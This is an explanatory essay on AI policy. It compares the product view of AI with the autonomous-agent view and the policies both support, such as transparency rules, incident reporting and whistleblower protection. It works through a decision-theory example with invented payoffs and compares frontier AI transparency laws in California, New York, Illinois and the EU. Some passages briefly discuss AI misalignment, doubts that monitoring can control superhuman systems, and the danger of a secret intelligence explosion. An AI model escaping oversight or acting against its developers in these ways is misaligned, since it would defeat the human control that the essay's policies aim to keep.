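# AI Policies Supported by Both the Product View and the Autonomous-Agent View

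## Two views of AI and the policies they share

People who disagree about what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will become often support the same rules for it. Some regard AI as a product, a tool that governments can manage through the companies that develop and deploy it, mostly with existing courts, regulators and other institutions. Others expect AI systems to pursue their own goals and surpass human abilities, which would make the systems' behaviour the main danger. Members of both groups want governments to require transparency from AI developers, collect incident reports, protect whistleblowers, build the capacity to test AI models, and improve the measurement of AI's abilities and effects. Most of these measures concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually define these developers by the computing power they use in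 training, their revenue or their spending.

The "product view" and the "agent view" each cover a wide range of opinions. The best-known statement of each view appeared in April 2025.

### AI as a tool

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, as other normal technologies such as electricity and the internet did, and that people can and should stay in control of it.

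They argue that change will be slow because it happens in stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products on it, people and firms start to use the products, and eventually whole industries reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. After Edison opened his first central generating station, nearly forty years passed before electric power showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around the production line. Where mistakes can kill people, caution slows adoption further. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, later argued that because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not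 when companies develop it, society has many points at which to intervene and need not worry as much about how fast capabilities grow.

A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen email filters, browsers and staff training than try to build a model that nobody can misuse. They expect such defences to help against misalignment (AI acting against the intent of its developer or user) as well. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is.

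### AI as an agent

Eleven days before that essay came out, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI 2027*, a detailed story, that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as that much detail allowed, and that working through a specific hypothesis can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely. The story depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the research even faster.

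The team's non-profit, the AI Futures Project, answered Narayanan and Kapoor a few months later in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The team disputes six claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can control AI without aligning it, that policymakers may set "speculative" risks aside, and that distant risks can wait.

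The team thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but the team cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through any institution. The adopters who matter most in the team's scenario are the AI companies, which face little regulation and are very good at using their own tools. The two sets of evidence do not really contradict each other, because a hospital can take decades to trust an algorithm with its patients while an AI company hands its research to AI within a few years. The teams disagree about whether events inside a handful of companies could move too fast for everyone else's caution to matter.

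Control matters more for policy. The AI Futures Project team agrees that auditing and monitoring will control AI systems near human level, and values these methods because they give people more time. They doubt that the methods will control anything much smarter. They compare this to security, where a good password stops an ordinary criminal but not a national intelligence agency. Spy agencies therefore also work to ensure their own agents are loyal. The counterpart for AI is alignment, which means training systems to behave in line with human values and expectations. On speculative risk, they recall early March 2020, when some observers thought a global pandemic was too uncertain to worry about because it still depended on unproven assumptions. They argue that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent.

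Neither team represents everyone who shares its view. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, notes that the journalist Ezra Klein used the two papers to represent two different positions, and himself describes AI as a social technology. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor by rejecting all talk of rogue minds as a metaphor that misdirects public concern. On the autonomous-agent side, Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, defines superintelligence as persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts, and treats it as a question of national readiness. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, reports that even staff within the AI Futures Project disagree about whether American controls on chip exports do any good.

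### The regimes they lead to

If AI is a product, the natural policies are safety rules for its uses, liability for the harm it does, competition among its makers, and resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the US regulator's review of medical devices and to the curbs on automated trading that followed the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. They see a role for liability, though victims may struggle to prove causation and the fear of lawsuits may discourage development. They reject "nonproliferation", their word for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it, export controls, and bans on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They think governments could not enforce these limits as training costs fall. They also fear that the limits would concentrate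 the market and leave many applications exposed to the flaws of the same few models.

If AI is an agent that may escape control, a regime that acts only after deployed systems cause harm acts too late. People who expect this want limits on who may build advanced AI and powers to slow or stop the work. Marsh, a guest writer with whom most of the AI Futures staff tentatively agree, proposes that the US government keep a registry of AI chips and prepare equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Both measures would support a future agreement with China that each side could verify. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Similar powers have also reached legislators. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian proposals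 that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that compromise between these regimes generally "is unlikely to work". They argue that defence against a superintelligence calls for central control over AI, while defence against people who misuse AI calls for spreading power and resources more widely. They make an exception for measures such as transparency, which reduce risk on either view and so don't require anyone to give anything up. In their September 2025 guide, they treat this kind of common ground as more important than agreement in beliefs. They add that even the easy measures will be very hard to carry out, and that if governments cannot manage those, there is little hope for the radical ones.

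### The joint essay of November 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop for members of the two teams. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an account of what the teams had in common, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), on 12 November. It states views shared by Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote the product-view essay, and three of the five people who wrote *AI 2027*: Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen.

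Much of the agreement depends on a definition. By "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) they mean AI that can learn, adapt and work autonomously at least as well as top humans, and so can do virtually everything people do, faster and at lower cost. In short, the eleven points are these:

1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI, if it came in the near future, would not be one.
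3. AI systems will probably soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. They may still fail at mundane tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment.
7. AI systems must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
8. Transparency, auditing and reporting do good.
9. Governments must build the capacity to track and understand the AI industry.
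10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret intelligence explosion, or anything like it, would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

Points 1 and 2 largely explain why the teams could agree on the rest. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that AI mostly works as a tool for now, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed or would no longer be useful if strong AGI arrived within a decade. So while AI remains mostly a tool, both teams are making policy for much the same technology.

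Point 8 contains five demands. Frontier developers should be required to be transparent about their safety measures. Independent auditors should regularly evaluate the safety of AI systems, during training and at the end of it. Governments should strengthen whistleblower protections. Independent researchers should have safe harbours, which shield them from legal trouble when they study a company's models. Developers should publish detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe. The word "required" appears only in the first demand, so the signatories leave open how far the law should compel the rest. The audits during training are the most surprising item for the product side to support, because they examine models that are still being developed. Seven months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that regulators rightly concentrate more on the use of AI than on its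 development, with transparency among the exceptions.

Under point 9, the five signatories ask for technical experts inside government who can follow AI's progress and spread. These experts would evaluate models by running structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, especially where national security is at stake. They would also solve coordination problems, for instance when the defence against a risk lies with hospitals or software firms rather than AI companies. Finally, they would work to understand new developments and respond to them.

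Point 11 comes closest to the teams' central disagreement. Some AI companies openly plan to automate their own research. Kokotajlo's team expects this to set off an "intelligence explosion", a burst of rapid gains in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other constraints, such as a shortage of real-world data, to hold such gains back. All five agree that rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic, because secrecy would prevent oversight and coordination. They therefore want information to move quickly from companies to the public about the latest capability trends, the guidelines and constraints companies try to instil in their models, their alignment and control techniques, and the related safety incidents and evaluation results. Incidents are included here rather than under point 8, though each team had separately endorsed incident reporting before.

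The policy points on the list mostly concern what outsiders should be able to learn about AI and who should be competent to interpret it. But point 7 would keep AI away from nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions, and the signatories also want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. The list does not cover licences, limits on training, liability or open models.

### Where resilience policy divides them

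Narayanan and Kapoor had covered much of this subject in April 2025, when they sorted policies for resilience into four categories. They call three of these "no regret" policies, meaning that they do more good than harm compared with inaction, whichever view of AI proves right.

The first policies protect the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets. Others build knowledge and skill through research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, and public understanding of AI. More direct safeguards include early warning systems, legal protection for researchers, adverse event reporting, and whistleblower protection. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people on all sides can support the policies listed so far.

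The remaining category includes promoting competition, partly through open model releases, giving defenders wide access to AI, and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these steps might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they cautiously recommend them and want governments to be ready to change course. The AI Futures Project team finds it odd to claim that governments will respond better to surprises when AI has spread beyond anyone's control. They ask whether a state could cut off money to terrorists more easily in a world of a few large banks or in one of thousands of cryptocurrencies. However, they do not want to ban open models while leaving corporate AI alone, and they expect corporate AI to become dangerous well before open models do. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a government should keep a small number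 of central points at which it can intervene, or whether such points are themselves a weakness.

The same team named transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation as policies that both sides recommend, and called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". The two sides overlap least on international cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as one of several ways to build capacity, while Marsh sees it as a step towards a treaty that limits the training of new models.

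The five measures in the table are better supported, though the two views have different reasons for them. Neither team argues for each measure individually, so several of the reasons are inferred from the rest of their writing.

| Measure | Why people with the product view want it | Why people with the agent view want it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency requirements | Regulators and researchers need evidence about how people use AI and how it fails, and companies hold most of it | Dangerous gains in capability may happen inside companies before the public sees any product |
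| Incident reporting | Existing databases draw on news reports, which give a biased sample of failures | Tests miss some misaligned behaviour, and an incident may be the first sign of it |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal harms that a company has commercial reasons to hide | If a company automates its research in secret, its staff may be the only witnesses |
| Government capacity to test models | Officials must react to effects that nobody can predict, and must avoid clumsy rules | A government that does not understand AI leaves the decisions to company leaders and to the race between them |
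| Better measurement | Benchmark scores say little about usefulness in real work, so policy needs data on adoption and impact | Governments need warning before AI can automate AI research |

One of these reasons is connected to Kokotajlo's own experience. According to 80,000 Hours, when he left the AI company OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it and so gave up equity worth millions of dollars.

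Others outside the two teams have since looked for measures of this kind. Fist, Khan and colleagues compiled their own list in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, after AI company employees had called on governments to "pace" frontier development.

### The product view in November 2026

A year after the joint essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) restated the product view and announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Bommasani, the new co-author, had helped develop the shared policies as lead author of the California report that led to the first US laws on frontier AI, and as a chair for the European Union's code of practice on the subject.

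They put forward four theses. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology. The speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. Institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. Society needs many defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one and resilience is the most neglected.

Kapoor and colleagues also place themselves on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and one for how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. They want to take both seriously, and they find that few people do. In their example from medicine, some people say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and others reply only that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply and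 then ask how to make trials faster.

The clearest shift concerns recursive self-improvement. The two original authors had barely discussed it in April 2025, and they explained in their guide that they did not expect it to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. In 2026, measuring it is at the top of their research agenda. They still doubt most forecasts of explosive progress, and report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced in the authors' first tests of open-ended research. But they plan to repeat the tests regularly as an early warning. They are now closer to the other team's view of what governments should monitor, though they still disagree about how governments should respond.

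Their proposed remedy has not changed much. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and look for protection beyond alignment and nonproliferation. They also put some of the AI industry's strongest critics, who mainly want to slow capabilities, in the same corner of the chart as the chief executives who promise a century of progress in a few years. They write that both groups often ignore organisations, regulation and society. If they mean the AI Futures Project, this criticism is only partly right. Marsh spends much of his paper on congressional committees, government hiring and the training of inspectors, which are the kind of bottlenecks the new lab wants to study.

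## What makes a policy safe to adopt under disagreement

A policy passes the no-regret test if it does better than inaction in every future that policymakers take seriously. Here there are two such futures, one in which the product view is right and one in which the agent view is right. People can adopt a policy that passes in both without agreeing on which future is more likely.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a slightly weaker standard called robustness. They want policymakers to prefer policies that stay helpful, "or at least not harmful", if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

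Neither standard requires a policy to be the best available. An example with invented numbers makes the difference clear.

### An invented example

Suppose a government can adopt one of three policies or do nothing. Doing nothing has a value of zero, in arbitrary units, and *p* is the probability that the agent view is right.

| Policy (all values invented) | Value in the product world | Value in the agent world | Expected value |
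|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency requirements | +1 | +4 | 1 + 3*p* |
| Restricting AI development | −6 | +20 | −6 + 26*p* |
| Wide release of AI models | +6 | −15 | 6 − 21*p* |

Restricting development may prevent a catastrophe in the agent world, but in the product world it gives up benefits and protects the largest companies from competition. Wide release is better than inaction in the product world and worse in the agent world. Transparency is the only no-regret policy in the table, meaning that it beats inaction in both worlds, but it is not the best policy in either. A government that knew it was in the product world would gain six times as much from wide release as from transparency, and one that knew it was in the agent world would gain five times as much from restriction.

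Someone who maximises expected value weights each payoff by its probability and adds the results. By that rule, transparency is the best policy only in the narrow range where *p* is between about 0.21 and 0.30. Below that range, wide release has the highest expected value, and above it, restriction does, although both are risky. At *p* = 0.1, wide release has an expected value of 3.9, compared with 1.3 for transparency. At *p* = 0.6, restriction has an expected value of 9.6, compared with 2.8 for transparency.

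The name "no-regret" is therefore a little misleading, because a no-regret policy only guarantees a result at least as good as doing nothing, whichever view is right. In decision theory, regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice in the same world. Transparency has a regret of 5 in the product world and 16 in the agent world. A government that wanted to minimize its worst possible regret would restrict development, where the worst regret is 12.

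Governments can usually adopt more than one policy. A transparency law can accompany either of the other two, and if the benefits add up, it improves the result by 1 or 4 in each case. The two camps can therefore support it for different reasons, which legal scholars call an incompletely theorised agreement, while they continue to argue about the other two policies.

### Why a compromise may suit neither world

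Narayanan and Kapoor expect compromise between the two camps to fail for most measures, because each camp's remedy aggravates the other camp's problem. In the example, an equal mix of restriction and wide release would be worth 0 in the product world and 2.5 in the agent world if the payoffs averaged, and transparency does better in both. Averaging can also overstate the value of the compromise, because the two halves can cancel each other out. For example, a strict licence for large laboratories does little for containment if anyone can download a similar model.

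Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology guide gives another reason not to design policy for a future halfway between the two views. They describe each view as a coherent account of how technology affects society, and they warn that people who mix the two may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They expect that if they are wrong, they will be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong. A policy designed for the halfway future would then suit conditions that neither camp expects.

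The AI Futures Project team doubts that the dilemma is so sharp. They say that real attempts at nonproliferation are mostly corporate regulations or treaties, such as an agreement between the United States and China to slow down together. They think such measures would reduce the concentration of power as well as the risk of misaligned AI, so they dispute the −6 in the example. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the +20, because they think nonproliferation usually worsens AI risks in the long run.

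The camps disagree about the payoffs as well as about *p*. This makes the test harder to pass, because each camp has to expect a shared policy to have better results than inaction. Transparency requirements probably pass, since both camps have asked for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor still call compromise "healthy" in research funding, where a government can pay for studies that matter to either side. They also accept that transparency rules require a bargain between industry and everyone else, but consider it mostly separate from the argument about AI's future.

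### The dispute over probabilities

If people could agree on *p*, they could calculate the best policy and would have less need for a no-regret one. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate such risks well enough to guide policy. They give their full case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

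"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" identifies three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use records of similar cases, as insurers do with drivers, but no past event is similar to human extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a physical model, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and its governance. The third is personal judgement, which varies enormously between forecasters.

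Their main evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods, spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median expert put the risk at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero, at least a hundred times lower.

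These figures measure extinction risk, not the chance that the agent view is right, but a much smaller disagreement about that chance would be enough to change the answer in the example. Someone who puts *p* at 0.15 should choose wide release, and someone who puts it at 0.35 should choose restriction.

Forecasters' track records do not show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never reports a probability below 1%. The second overstates the risk of any disaster with a probability below 1%, sometimes by a factor of thousands. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

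Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy, because they believe that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One such belief is that extinction has an almost infinite negative value because it would prevent all future lives, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs every other concern. They saw this worry about legitimacy in the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that people with very different values can accept, and they demand more justification for requiring a licence to build AI than for spending on defences.

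Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defends the use of numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way. People who refuse to give a number still have to say "unlikely" or "very unlikely", which conveys less. He also notes that when good forecasters give events a 17% chance, about 17% of those events happen.

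Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about the principle, but they object to using AI risk estimates in public policy, where officials have to justify their decisions to the people those decisions make worse off. Alexander's evidence on forecasting accuracy doesn't fully answer this objection, because it comes from fields such as politics, where forecasters soon find out whether they were right.

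Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). They recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates of AI risk", and she asks what range they mean. They also say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. She argues that they already rely on probabilities without stating them. She values forecasts partly because they show how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, when major news outlets still disagreed about whether it would happen.

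Aryeh Englander made a similar objection in a comment on AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called. He asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would make matters worse if the uncertainty is so deep. In their 2024 essay, they called for policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". Englander wanted policies that also help if the risk is high, and the no-regret test covers both cases.

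The AI Futures Project team finds Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities inconsistent. Narayanan and Kapoor think analysts can meaningfully estimate the risk of nuclear war, yet a quarter of forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more. They also take very seriously the danger that AI might erode social trust, though no one has a precise model of how that would happen.

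The critics are right that nobody can avoid judgements of likelihood altogether. Even the no-regret test requires policymakers to decide which futures are likely enough to consider, because no policy would pass if every conceivable future counted. But the critics have not offered a value of *p* that both camps would accept, and without one, a measure that works at any value is clearly attractive.

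That attraction can lead a government to forgo a larger gain. If *p* were 0.9, a government that stopped at transparency would gain 3.7, when it could have expected 17.4 from restriction. The AI Futures Project team also wants everyone to adopt the measures both sides favour, but insists that governments will still have to weigh the others, and should do so knowing that AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

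### What information is worth

Most of the shared measures produce information, and much of their benefit comes from the decisions people make with it. The table leaves this benefit out. Decision theorists calculate the value of information by comparing the best choice a person can make after learning something with the best choice they could have made before.

Suppose that *p* = 0.25 and the government must choose between restriction and wide release without knowing which world it is in. Restriction has an expected value of 0.5 and wide release 0.75, so the government chooses wide release. Now suppose that it can find out which world it is in before choosing. In the agent world it restricts development and gains 20, and in the product world it releases models widely and gains 6. The expected value is then 9.5, so perfect information is worth 8.75, the difference between 9.5 and 0.75. This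 is more than twice the gain of 4 from transparency in the world where transparency does better.

Real evidence is less reliable. A warning sign that is right four times out of five in either world would raise the expected value to 5.95, so it would be worth 5.2. Even fairly poor evidence can be valuable when the policies lead to such different results.

However, information is useful only if it can change a decision. A government that would choose wide release whatever it learned would still expect 0.75. Evidence is also useless if it arrives after the choice has become irreversible, or if each camp explains every result in its own way. The latter is a real danger. The organisers of the forecasting tournament reported that few people changed their minds, even though the organisers had offered money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that evidence will ever resolve the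 differences between the camps.

They nevertheless want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as an important goal, and to weigh each AI policy's effect on the available evidence along with its other effects. Open models, for example, let more researchers study the risks, while closed models make it easier to monitor how people use them. To make new evidence matter, Hickman suggests that people state in advance how much a particular event would change their estimates. One of her examples is an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. Legislators could similarly decide beforehand which findings would bring a rule into force.

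### Building capacity before choosing the rules

The idea of keeping choices open is central to a strategy that Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, set out for the Institute for Law & AI. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now while they build up the ability to regulate well later, if it becomes clear that they must. Their case rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
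2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

The fourth assumption explains the urgency. If a government could recruit experts and set up secure information channels in a few weeks, it could wait. A preview version of Winter and Bullock's essay also assumed that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published list omits this assumption, so people who expect the opposite can also accept the argument.

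The proposed measures overlap heavily with the shared policies, though companies would send their more sensitive details to the government in confidence instead of publishing them. Governments would also hire more experts, perhaps with a reserve corps of private-company employees for emergencies, and write security standards to help AI companies keep their models from being stolen.

Winter and Bullock also want rules that an agency can update. California's 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for its leading system. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature could pass another bill.

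The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should devote an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital to these preparations. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost many times over. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of expected-value reasoning. The two pairs can therefore support the same testing agency but disagree completely about its budget. If the product view is right, a modest agency might pay for itself by finding ordinary faults in AI systems, but an almost unlimited budget would be much harder to justify. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their policies would be redundant if AI progress stalled.

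Bullock (2026) claims that radical optionality is better than the status quo "under most worldviews". He acknowledges that a libertarian may see it as giving the government the capacity to intervene and trusting it not to invent reasons to do so. The example shows how serious this objection could be. Restricting development in the product world causes a loss of 6. If the capacity created by a transparency law raises the chance of that mistake by more than 1/6, the expected loss exceeds the law's benefit of 1.

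Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that gathering information gives officials little power to abuse. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. As a warning, they cite the dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation. The case points to a future that the two-world test doesn't cover, in which the government is the main danger. Some kinds of state capacity that pass the test in both the product world and the agent world could fail in that future.

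A reader who commented on Bullock's article liked the separation between building capacity and using it, but thought the harder problem would be deciding when to act. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs, but the two camps would still have to agree on the condition.

### How a shared measure can lose the label

A measure that is better than inaction in principle can become a harmful law. The margin is smallest in the product world, where transparency is worth only 1 in the example, so any compliance cost above 1 would make inaction the better choice.

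Winter and Bullock expect the burden to be small. They describe a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration abandoned as roughly equivalent to one email every few months from each of about five companies. This comparison is only illustrative, and it leaves out the work of preparing the email's contents. The companies did not object to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would have to report and how often. A badly drafted law could impose a larger burden. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against making the developers of general-purpose models responsible for risks in particular uses that they cannot foresee.

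Disclosure can also leak secrets. Winter and Bullock would reduce this risk by sending sensitive information to the government and keeping it out of public documents. The government then has to protect that information, and Winter and Bullock think US states generally lack the capacity to do so. A leak mainly hurts the company that loses its secrets if the product view is right, but it could also help a less careful developer catch up if the agent view is right. Whistleblower laws carry a similar risk if they are so broad that employees can take trade secrets without any real benefit to the public.

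Opportunity costs are harder to see because they depend on what legislators would otherwise have done. In the agent world, restriction is worth 20 and transparency 4. If a transparency law persuaded legislators that they had dealt with the problem, and so reduced the chance of restriction by more than 20 percentage points, it would do more harm than good. Winter and Bullock advise people who want stricter rules to support the modest measures and keep campaigning for the rest. They argue that an international ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. If they are right, a transparency law displaces very little for now, but it would displace more as stricter rules became politically possible.

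Finally, legislators may attach a shared measure to a contested one. Winter and Bullock note that Congress usually packages pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, with new federal rules. If a bill combined the transparency requirements from the example with another provision worth +2 in the product world and −5 in the agent world, the whole bill would be worth +3 in the product world and −1 in the agent world. People with the product view would prefer it to transparency alone, but it would no longer be a no-regret policy.

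## Transparency requirements for AI developers

Three US states and the European Union have passed transparency requirements of the kind both views support. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of the largest general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice explains how they can comply. The state laws let companies choose most of their own safety measures but require them to describe those measures and follow them as described.

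### How the duty works in California

California's law is the best example because New York and Illinois copied most of it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers.

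A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from using models internally. The law sets no minimum standard of safety, but the company must follow whatever it has written, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise little. The company can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

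When a company releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers only need to give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The "system card" that many developers already publish with a new model can serve as the report.

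Some information goes only to the government. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Companies use the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* to file these summaries and to report critical safety incidents. The state's public records law exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from disclosure.

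California does not require audits of these documents. It relies on its own officials, employees who report violations, and the threat of a lawsuit. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with $10 billion in revenue would lose at most 0.01% of it per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, although the ban covers smaller ones too.

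### The four regimes compared

The table compares California's law with New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU information comes mainly from a summary by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
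|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | More than 10^25 operations, but the AI Office can add or exempt models |
| Threshold for the heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | None |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, with more detail | Public | To the AI Office, with a public summary only where risk management needs one |
| Report on a new model | Public, by the day of release | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries | To the AI Office before release, with a public summary only where risk management needs one |
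| Risk from internal deployment | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York | No equivalent quarterly summary |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance | Independent evaluators for most new frontier models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
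| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The American laws require companies to disclose more to the public than the EU does, while the EU requires them to disclose more to the regulator. A European model report must describe the model's architecture and justify the company's view that the remaining risks are acceptable, but citizens may see only a summary of the report, or nothing. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has declined and must show in another adequate way that it complies with the Act.

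New York's law became more like California's after Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the first version. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", then signed the agreed amendments the following March. New York's text is still a little stricter. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, while in California it need only describe how it "approaches" the topic. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, so it could tighten vague duties without new legislation.

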